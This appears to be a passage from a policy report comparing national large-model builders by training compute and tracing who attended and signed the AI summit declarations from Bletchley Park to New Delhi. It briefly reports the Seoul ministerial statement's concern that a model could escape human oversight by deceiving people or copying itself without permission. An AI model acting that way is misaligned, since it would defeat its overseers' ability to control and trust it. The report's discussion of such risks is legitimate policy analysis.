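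The evidence for ALLaM, a state-backed family of Arabic models, is much better, but the models are smaller. Its developers trained one version with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. They built larger versions on top of Meta's Llama 2. Saudi Arabia is therefore either one of very few countries above 10^25 FLOP or a modest builder just above 10^23, depending on whether one accepts Aramco's claim.

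### Japan, India and Switzerland

Japan's government pays for computing time and divides it among several developers. One of them, the National Institute of Informatics, trained LLM-jp-3 172B from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens and released it in December 2024. Training the 172-billion-parameter model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H100s in Google's cloud.

Japan has also trained a model on domestically designed processors. Fugaku-LLM, from 2024, was trained on the Fugaku supercomputer, which uses chips designed by Fujitsu. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 380 billion tokens, using 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a third of the lowest threshold commonly used to define a large model, even though Fugaku had been the world's fastest supercomputer a few years earlier.

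India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees, roughly $1.2 billion. A year later the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Sarvam's next release, in May 2025, disappointed many Indian commentators because the company had built it on a model from Mistral.

In February 2026, the Indian company Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger one has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. India should therefore count as a builder at the 10^23 threshold, although it was missing from the list of 19 countries in August 2026. The omission seems to reflect a delay or a gap in the database.

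Switzerland's Apertus is the most public of these models in both funding and openness. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using public money for nearly all of the work. They released it in September 2025 along with the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training ran on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer whose main processors come from Nvidia.

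Because Apertus is so open, outsiders can check much more about it than about most national models. Switzerland, which has about nine million people, used nearly four times as much compute to train it as SK Telecom used for A.X K2, although SK Telecom trained its model a year later and with better methods.

### Israel and Russia

The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs trained its first large language model in 2021. Its Jamba 1.5 Large, released in August 2024, has 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active, and was trained on Nvidia H100s. Its training compute probably reached 10^24 FLOP, which would have required only 1.8 trillion tokens. Private investors, including Google and Nvidia, provided most of AI21's funding.

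Russia has two main developers, the internet company Yandex and Sber, a bank in which the state owns a majority stake. In 2022 Yandex trained YaLM-100B for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100s. Since then, American export controls have cut off legal supplies of such chips. Sber nevertheless released GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and would have needed 4.6 trillion training tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP, a plausible number for a model from 2025. If Sber's account is right, export controls have not stopped Russia from building models about as large as South Korea's, though they have probably made it harder and more expensive.

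### Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's position among countries that build large AI models depends almost entirely on whether DeepMind's work is credited to it or to the United States. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is still run from London, but Google pays for the research, supplies its own specialised chips and owns the Gemini models. Many of the people who build Gemini work in California.

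If only DeepMind's work before its 2023 merger with Google Brain is counted, the United Kingdom meets the lowest threshold but not the 10^24 FLOP one. DeepMind's two best-known language models from that period, Gopher and Chinchilla, each took about 5 or 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. The United Kingdom passes 10^24 only if it gets credit for Gemini.

British ministers can regulate Google DeepMind's London office and easily talk to its researchers, which most governments can't. But they don't control the chips or the weights, and they can't order the company to serve British customers if the American government forbids it. The United Kingdom is therefore one of the world's main builders of AI for the purposes of skills and research policy, but it is closer to a favoured customer when the policy concerns secure access.

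### Countries that adapt foreign models

Many governments have decided that training a large model from scratch isn't worth the money. Instead, they adapt open-weight models to local languages, sometimes together with neighbouring countries.

Singapore's SEA-LION models serve Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, trained the first versions from scratch, with at most 7 billion parameters. Later versions were built on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 on Alibaba's Qwen. So although AI Singapore could train a model from scratch, it judged that starting from a stronger foreign one would better serve speakers of Indonesian, Thai or Tamil.

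Latam-GPT, launched in February 2026, is a regional project led by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA. Its partners in about 15 countries contributed text from their libraries, universities and governments. The team used Amazon's cloud to further train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this text. The direct budget was about $550,000, less than a twentieth of Kan and colleagues' estimate for Motif 3.

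The Nigerian government released N-ATLaS in September 2025. A local company, Awarri, made it by adapting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Recorded speech and text in those languages were scarce, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had collected much of either.

To get a large improvement in general ability, all three projects would have to start again from a newer foreign model.

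### Which countries pass a stricter test

A strict list of builders could include only countries with a model trained from scratch using more than 10^24 FLOP. The table applies that rule to one leading or well-documented model from each country. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Country | Developer and model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Starting point | Main funding | Chips | Passes? |
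|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion (33 billion) | 8.5 trillion | Scratch | Company and state | Nvidia | Yes |
| France | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion (41 billion) | – | Scratch | Private | Nvidia | Yes |
| UAE | TII, Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | Scratch | State | Nvidia | Yes |
| Japan | NII, LLM-jp-3 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | Scratch | State | Nvidia | Yes |
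| Switzerland | Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Scratch | State | Nvidia | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere, Command A | 111 billion | – | Scratch | Mostly private | Nvidia | Probably |
| Israel | AI21, Jamba 1.5 Large | 398 billion (94 billion) | – | Scratch | Private | Nvidia | Probably |
| Russia | Sber, GigaChat 3 Ultra | 702 billion (36 billion) | – | Scratch | State-owned bank | – | Probably |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco, Metabrain | 250 billion | 7 trillion | – | State oil company | – | Unclear |
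| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, Gemini | – | – | Scratch | Google | Google | Only with credit for Gemini |
| India | Sarvam-105B | 105 billion (10 billion) | 12 trillion | Scratch | Private and state | Nvidia | No |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v4 | 32 billion | – | Qwen | State | – | No |
| Chile and partners | Latam-GPT | 70 billion | – | Llama | Public bodies | – | No |
| Nigeria | N-ATLaS | 8 billion | – | Llama | State | – | No |

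Five of these countries pass, and three more probably do. Counting Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, up to ten countries outside the United States and China could pass.

Several of the 19 countries above 10^23 FLOP would probably drop off the list. Bulgaria's BgGPT and Ukraine's recent national-language models build on Google's Gemma, and Poland's Bielik builds on a Mistral model. Finland has trained models from scratch, but the best known of them, Poro and Viking, used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Germany would also drop off unless it got credit for work with Cohere or for a model that its developers haven't described. India would be added to a list with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but not to one with a threshold of 10^24.

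By the formula, Motif 3 falls 1% short of the stricter compute threshold, although it beat three Korean models that are all probably above it. If Motif had been South Korea's only developer, the country would have failed the test with its most capable model. Compute is a reasonable way to exclude very small projects, but a poor way to rank the rest.

Finished models are also much rarer than announcements. South Korea has four large models that anyone can download, but its frontier programme so far has only a budget and a timetable. Most of the $919 billion of Korean data-centre investment that Kan and colleagues describe is also still at the planning stage, with completion due between 2029 and 2035. Governments publicise the programmes they launch but seldom the ones they drop, so a count of national AI programmes would badly overstate the number of countries that build large models.

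Even for finished models, nearly all the details come from the developers, who choose which tests to publish. Weights alone can't always show whether a model was trained from scratch. Upstage settled its dispute by opening its training records, which few other companies in the table have done. Developers that publish nothing, such as those working for armed forces, don't appear here.

### Whether national models reduce dependence

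Supporters of national models worry most about losing access to foreign ones. Kan and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on the best American models depends on the decisions of two companies and the American government, and note that the government temporarily blocked one Claude model in 2026 and delayed releases from OpenAI. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, but their licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns over $20 million a year by offering models as a service must negotiate separately with Moonshot AI to serve Kimi K3. Developers can also stop publishing weights at any time, which would leave users with an ageing model.

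Training a model also teaches people how to do it. An industry official told Nam that the Korean competition had increased the country's AI talent, and the teams' progress supports this. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its previous model, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. A government with such engineers can judge foreign developers' claims for itself and has a domestic alternative when it negotiates with them.

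The gains in language are narrower than supporters often suggest. Upstage found that foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar Open 2 for the same Korean text, which makes the text more expensive to process. In Upstage's own tests, Solar Open 2 had the highest average on Korean benchmarks of any model compared. Yet over 80% of its training text was in English. Good performance in Korean seems to require a strong general model and some careful work on Korean material. Developers in Singapore and Nigeria try to get a similar benefit by adapting general models built by others.

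Critics answer that such programmes replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. About 83% of the budget for South Korea's frontier programme is for Nvidia hardware, and nearly every model in the table whose chips are known ran on Nvidia chips. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design AI chips, but Kan and colleagues judge them to be clearly behind Nvidia and AMD. Kan and colleagues also call Nvidia the biggest supporter of sovereign AI, because it risks ending up with only a handful of giant customers, most of which are designing their own chips, and governments are new customers that aren't.

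Losing access to chips does less immediate harm than losing access to a model. If the United States stopped selling chips to South Korea, the Korean models and the chips already in the country would keep working, and the damage would come gradually as the hardware aged. If an American company cut off its service, Korean users would lose it that day. A national model therefore protects fairly well against a sudden cut-off but only weakly against a long embargo.

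That defence only helps if the model is good enough to use. A country could get much of the same protection at almost no cost by downloading the best open-weight model and keeping a copy. The strongest reason to train from scratch is to gain the ability to build the next model, which a download doesn't provide. That ability is more useful to a country that keeps training models for years than to one that trains a single model for a launch event.

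Maintaining the skills to build large models may cost less than many governments assume. If $15 million really covers the computing for a model like Motif 3, most medium-sized countries could afford to train one every year, though they would still need to find and keep the engineers. But the South Korean government doesn't expect to catch up with the frontier even with $3.5 billion.

South Korea also has leverage that hardly any other country in the table has. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make the advanced memory that Nvidia's processors need, so Nvidia depends on South Korea as well. Kan and colleagues expect closer ties with those companies to help the country plan its supply of new chips, although nothing made public so far guarantees it a share. Switzerland, India or the United Arab Emirates could copy the Korean competition, but they would have much less to offer Nvidia in return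 for the same chips.

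## Who was invited to the AI summits and who came

Countries that build large models were heavily over-represented at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Fifteen of the 28 countries that attended are now among the 19 with a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Later summits drew many more countries, and at least four-fifths of those at the New Delhi summit have no such model. But the hosts didn't open every session to every country, so a guest list doesn't show who attended the smaller meetings.

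### How Britain chose its guests

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set a limit of around 100 participants, from "a small number of countries" and from companies, universities and civil society groups that had already thought about the most advanced AI. The summit would focus on the risks that people would misuse such models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, or lose control of them. The government left bias, misinformation and job losses mostly to existing bodies such as the OECD. People without an invitation could follow four workshops beforehand or ask the organisers questions on social media.

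The UK government also considered national security when it decided whom to invite, the minister Paul Scully said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He was replying to an MP who had asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI had an invitation, which he didn't answer directly. BGI isn't on the final list.

That list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the British hosts, along with 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, 40 companies and other private organisations, and 7 international bodies. If each sent just one person, about 120 people came, so the government probably went a little over its attendance limit.

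Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that executives at medium-sized, publicly listed technology companies complained that only companies with the largest models were invited. This can't be quite right, because the list includes Darktrace, a British security company that was medium-sized and publicly listed, and several organisations that had never trained a large model.

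The list of governments is also slightly uncertain. It includes New Zealand but not Chile, while the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes Chile but not New Zealand. The government explained in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) that the attendee list shows only who had confirmed before the summit. New Zealand was still forming a government after its October election, which may be why it dropped out. The total is 28 either way. Neither document shows which countries declined an invitation, so readers can't distinguish them from countries that were never invited.

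Nine of the 28 countries named in the declaration were European, including Ukraine. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries, and Brazil and Chile the only Latin American ones. Six of the European Union's 27 members, all in western Europe, attended individually.

### The argument over inviting China

China was the most controversial guest. Foreign minister James Cleverly defended the invitation in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, arguing that Britain couldn't protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Some of the strongest opposition came from his own party. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing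 China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* reported that Japan also criticized the invitation.

Specialists also disagreed about inviting China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, described possible drawbacks: other guests might be less keen to come, participants might agree on less, and some might not speak freely with Chinese officials in the room. GovAI thought smaller side meetings could partly solve the problem.

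China is the second-largest builder of advanced AI models, which strengthens the case for its invitation to a summit about them.

China accepted the invitation, but its hosts could not be sure it would attend. Two days before the opening, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw, partly because the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports. China did attend, sending Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology.

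### The two meetings on the second day

Wu took part openly on the first day but was missing from the handshakes and the official photograph on the second. Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* reported that the Chinese ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting after all. Some observers guessed that China had rejected the second day's agreement on testing AI models, but Reuters said that Wu may have been too junior to appear with the leaders.

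Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a fuller explanation a week later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Two meetings had taken place that day. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. They agreed to produce a scientific report on AI, with each country nominating experts. Sunak chaired the other, where like-minded governments and AI companies discussed testing models before their release. Clifford said the organisers had decided early on not to include China in that discussion, so China hadn't refused to join the testing agreement.

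Ten countries and the European Union attended Sunak's meeting, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Clifford said Britain had invited nine developers: seven companies that had already made safety commitments to the White House, plus France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list but not in this meeting.

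Clifford gave two reasons for leaving China out. The first was that Chinese AI companies didn't serve customers abroad and Western ones didn't serve customers in China, so the two groups of governments had different companies to deal with. This doesn't explain why 17 other countries at the summit were left out. People in India, Brazil and Kenya could use American models, so their governments had good reason to care how companies tested those models.

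The second reason, that the testing group shared values and a long history of security cooperation, fits the membership much better. Being able to build models wasn't enough for a country to be included. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which developed Falcon-180B, was at the summit, but the Emirati government wasn't in the testing meeting. Italy's government was in that meeting, although Italy had no large model on the list.

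The governments in the meeting planned to share test results with other countries where companies would offer the models, if they could do so safely. They also hoped to help developing countries build their own testing capacity. But governments outside the meeting had no say in how the testing would work. Clifford told MPs that the place of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) had come up a lot at the summit.

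### How the guest list compares with the list of builders

Of the 19 states on Our World in Data's list of builders, 15 attended the Bletchley Park summit: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The four model-building countries that did not attend were Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and Russia. The first three belong to the European Union, so the EU's delegation represented them indirectly. Russia had no such representation, and an invitation from Britain would have been very surprising because Britain was arming Ukraine against Russia's invasion at the time.

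The other 13 guests had no model on the list: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Spain and Türkiye. The attendee list has New Zealand instead of Chile, which doesn't change the total.

| UN member states | Total | At Bletchley Park | In the testing meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 10^23 FLOP list (August 2026) | 19 | 15 | 9 |
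| Not on the list | 174 | 13 | 1 |

About 79% of the builders came, compared with 7% of other countries. Rich and populous countries are more likely to build large models, and they also get invited to most international meetings, so this gap doesn't prove that Britain chose its guests for their models. Nearly all of the 13 guests without a model are fairly rich or populous, with Rwanda the clearest exception.

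The comparison also uses a list from nearly three years after the summit, so it overstates how many guests had a large model of their own at the time. Epoch AI's April 2024 list, which is much closer to the summit, has only 11 such countries. Nine of them, all but Finland and Russia, were at Bletchley Park. By that list, 19 of the 28 guests had no large model of their own. Six of those 19 have since joined the list: Australia, Canada, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Ukraine.

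India probably also belongs on the 2026 list because of Sarvam AI's larger model. If it is added, 16 of 20 builders came, along with 12 other countries. At the stricter threshold of 10^24 FLOP, ten countries pass or probably pass, including the United States and China but not the doubtful cases of Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Of these ten, only Russia was absent.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, they used the same invitation list as for Bletchley Park and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. CSIS also reported that attendance was down, which it expected because the hosts had billed the event as a "mini summit".

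Official documents give three different totals for the countries involved in the AI Seoul Summit. The participant list has 20 governments, including China's (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers' statement names 27 countries and the European Union (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The programme refers to representatives from 30 countries (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

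The best estimate is that 28 countries took part in the ministers' session in Seoul. Eight countries are named in the ministers' statement but not on the participant list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They probably took part, because the ministers said they based their statement on the discussion at the session. China was on the participant list but not in the statement, which brings the total to 28. The programme's figure of 30 may refer to all the countries working on the scientific report agreed at Bletchley Park, whether or not they came to Seoul.

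The total was the same as at Bletchley Park, but Mexico and New Zealand were new, and Brazil and Ireland were missing. No new region was represented, and the same 15 countries that build large AI models took part.

The participant list includes 14 of the 15 builders that had been at Bletchley Park but only 6 of the 13 other guests, which suggests that builders were more committed. Rwanda is the only African country on the list, and there are no Latin American countries. The number of universities, research bodies and civil society groups fell from 46 to 9, and the number of companies and other private organisations from 40 to 18.

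The leaders' session again had a much shorter guest list, which included the same ten countries and the European Union as Sunak's testing meeting six months earlier. The leaders met by video, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, so lack of space can't explain the small group. The ten countries had become a fairly stable inner group, and they agreed at the Seoul summit to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

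### Paris, February 2025

France made the third summit much larger and invited India to co-chair it. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. The broader agenda gave more countries a reason to come, since a government can care about jobs or public services even if its country has no frontier AI developer.

The summit's closing statement refers to participants from over 100 countries. They came from companies, universities and civil society groups as well as governments, so a country could be counted because one of its professors came, even if its government sent no one. The figure doesn't identify the countries, so it can't be used to count how many of the 19 builders were there.

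China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit, a far more senior official than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley Park. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance. Participants still needed an invitation from the host.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South and the first that people could attend without an invitation. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that representatives of more than 100 countries came, and one reported total is 118. The leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain attended, as did those of Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, three countries that had not been at Bletchley Park or in Seoul. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, also attended.

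Only two of those eight countries, France and Switzerland, are on the list of 19 builders. The Bletchley comparison can't be repeated exactly without a full list of attending governments, but the minimum number of countries without a model can be calculated. Even if all 19 builders came, at least 81 of the first 100 countries had no model on the list. Counting India as a builder lowers that to 80. At Bletchley Park, 13 of the 28 guests, or 46%, had no model.

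China, one of the countries that build large AI models, seems to have been largely absent from the summit. A participant described Chinese attendance as "almost nonexistent". This is only one person's impression, but it is believable because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the summit's declaration, so endorsements are a poor guide to the size of a country's delegation.

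*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) relays criticism of the dates from Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House's science and technology office. Nelson pointed out that the summit also coincided with the start of Ramadan, and that both clashes kept people away.

Open admission didn't give everyone access to the main discussions. Nelson welcomed the wider attendance but said that civil society groups were shut out of those discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. Nelson raised this on a panel held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo also cite an analysis of the agenda by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that supported this criticism. The clearest complaint in New Delhi was that companies got better access than civil society,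 whereas the inner group at Bletchley Park had been mainly allied governments.

### Why the head counts don't compare

Alanoca and Okolo report that 100 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. By those figures, attendance grew 6,000-fold in a little over two years, while the number of countries grew about fourfold.

The figures measure different things. The British figure is close to the planned limit for invited guests, while the Indian figure covers everyone recorded at a five-day event that included a trade fair open to the public. If 100 governments had each sent 20 officials, they would have made up only a third of 1% of the Indian total.

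| Summit | Admission | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | By invitation | 28 and the EU | About 100 |
| Seoul, 2024 | By invitation | About 28 and the EU | – |
| Paris, 2025 | By invitation | Over 100, counting all participants | Over 1,000 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open to the public | Over 100 | 600,000 recorded |

The number of countries is a better measure of how far the summits have opened up, but the figures aren't directly comparable either. The figures for Bletchley Park and Seoul count governments, while the Paris figure also counts countries represented only by private participants. A fair comparison would count the governments with a seat in the main political session, but that number is much harder to find for the two later summits.

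### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland hasn't yet said how many countries it will invite to the fifth summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications expects participants from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. A series of events before the summit, called Road to Geneva, will be open to all these groups. Britain also held events before the Bletchley Park summit for people who wouldn't be at the summit itself, so the open events don't guarantee that the Geneva summit will be open too.

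Swiss officials described the 2027 Geneva summit as an inclusive platform in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), and said its name reflected Switzerland's neutrality. Federal councillor Albert Rösti said Switzerland would emphasise participation by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

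Without support, the cost of attending could keep small delegations from poor countries away, even if they are invited. Alanoca and Okolo note that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that many participants will need visas. They call for support for those who need it most.

The attendance figure for the Geneva summit may also be hard to interpret. The summit will take place alongside AI for Good, a large annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to an event listing from the Social Science Research Council. If the organisers count visitors to both events together, the total will be a poor measure of attendance at the summit.

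The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo. Its government was not part of the testing meeting at Bletchley Park or the leaders' session in Seoul, but as host it will be able to choose the guests. Every past or planned host is on the list of 19 builders except India, which probably belongs there. Countries without a large model have many more seats at the summits than they did in 2023, but none has yet had the chance to choose the guests.

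## Who signed the summit declarations

The number of countries endorsing a summit declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley Park in 2023 to 90 at New Delhi in 2026. All 19 countries on the list of builders endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but the declaration doesn't mention severe risks from AI.

None of these declarations is legally binding, so other governments can complain if a signatory breaks its promises but can't take it to court.

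### Bletchley Park and Seoul

All 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Russia was the most notable absentee. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers were responsible for testing their own models.

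The governments themselves promised much less. According to Computer Weekly's *10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* (2024), they agreed to cooperate to identify shared risks, study them scientifically and develop policies that matched the severity of each risk. They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

At that next meeting, in Seoul, governments issued two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The same ten countries had discussed model testing with AI companies at Bletchley Park, so China, India and every country in Africa and Latin America were not among the signatories. The leaders backed creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, and said they wanted to link them in an international network. The institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and design tests together,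 but the leaders didn't commit them to any of this.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The version published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes two severe risks. A model could help non-state groups to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised that they had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of any such models developed in their own countries.

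They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, less than nine months later. The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers themselves wrote only of an "ambition" to develop proposals.

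China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, although Chinese officials attended in person and joined that day's discussion of AI safety. The British announcement gives no reason. Brazil and Ireland are the only other countries that signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement.

At least one Chinese company was among the 16 AI companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. The Chinese government's missing signature is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers would accept.

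### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed it, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. This matches the total of 60 countries and organisations in ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). In the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders gives a total of 62, perhaps because two more signed later.

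Fifty-eight countries, about 30% of the UN's members, signed the 2025 Paris declaration, twice as many as signed at Bletchley Park. China, India and Japan were among them. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed the 2023 and 2024 declarations, did not sign.

A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to TVC News.

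The American government's reasons are less clear. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* noted on the day that neither government had yet explained itself. The best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he attacked excessive regulation of technology. If the speech reflects the real reason, the two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons, since Britain wanted governments to say more about governing AI while the United States wanted them to govern it less.

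The statement had much less on severe risks than the Seoul texts. Its signatories called for wider access to AI, warned against market concentration and welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use. In a paragraph on trust and safety, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the governments praised the earlier summits. They also promised to keep working on risks to information integrity, such as disinformation. Reporters Without Borders welcomed that promise but found no concrete measures behind it.

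The Paris statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Of the 27 countries that had signed up to the work on thresholds, at most 25 signed the statement, and none of those insisted that it include them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Deccan Herald that such vague pledges were "a step backwards". He had wanted governments to turn the companies' voluntary promises into a legal duty to test new systems before release and share the results. The AI developer Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

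### How many countries signed in New Delhi

News reports give different numbers of signatories for the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Most of the differences come from counting organisations as countries or from counting on different days.

At first, 86 countries and two international organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and on 24 February the Indian government announced a total of 91 signatories (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). These include 89 countries, or 46% of the UN's 193 members.

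One more country has signed since then. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 signatories: 90 UN member states, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. This raises the share of UN member states that have signed to 47%.

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
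| 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Current official list | 90 | 2 | 92 |

Headlines such as NewKerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) wrongly count the two organisations as nations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave the correct number of countries for late February, 89, but mentioned only one of the two organisations, the EU.

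The 90 signatory countries have about three-quarters of the world's population, mostly because India and China signed. They include all 19 states on the list of builders, including Russia, which had signed nothing at Bletchley Park or in Seoul. The other 71 have no model on that list, although India probably should have one.

| UN member states | Total | Signed at Bletchley Park | Signed the New Delhi Declaration |
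|---|---|---|---|
| On the 10^23 FLOP list (August 2026) | 19 | 15 (79%) | 19 (100%) |
| Not on the list | 174 | 13 (7%) | 71 (41%) |

A country without a large model was about five times as likely to have signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley Park, but the increase was uneven. All 27 EU members signed, compared with 12 of Africa's 54 states and 13 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

South Africa, Argentina, Pakistan and Malaysia, which hosts a great many AI chips, are among the countries that did not sign in New Delhi. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, are the only two of the 28 Bletchley signatories that did not sign in New Delhi.

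### What the New Delhi signatories agreed to

The New Delhi signatories mostly agreed to "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers. The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never the words "risk", "safety" or "testing".

The closest passage is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI". In it, the governments recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policies. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may choose to use.

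This makes the British signature hard to reconcile with Britain's refusal to sign in Paris a year earlier. Britain said then that the Paris statement had too little on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text had no more. The British government may have changed its mind about what such declarations are for, or its stated reason in Paris may not have been the whole reason.

The American signature is easier to understand. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the summit. The declaration didn't call for such oversight, so the United States could still endorse it.

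Nolan also reported that several people at the summit thought the official outcome fell short of the discussions there. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with greater urgency than ever, but that none of this had made it into the official text.

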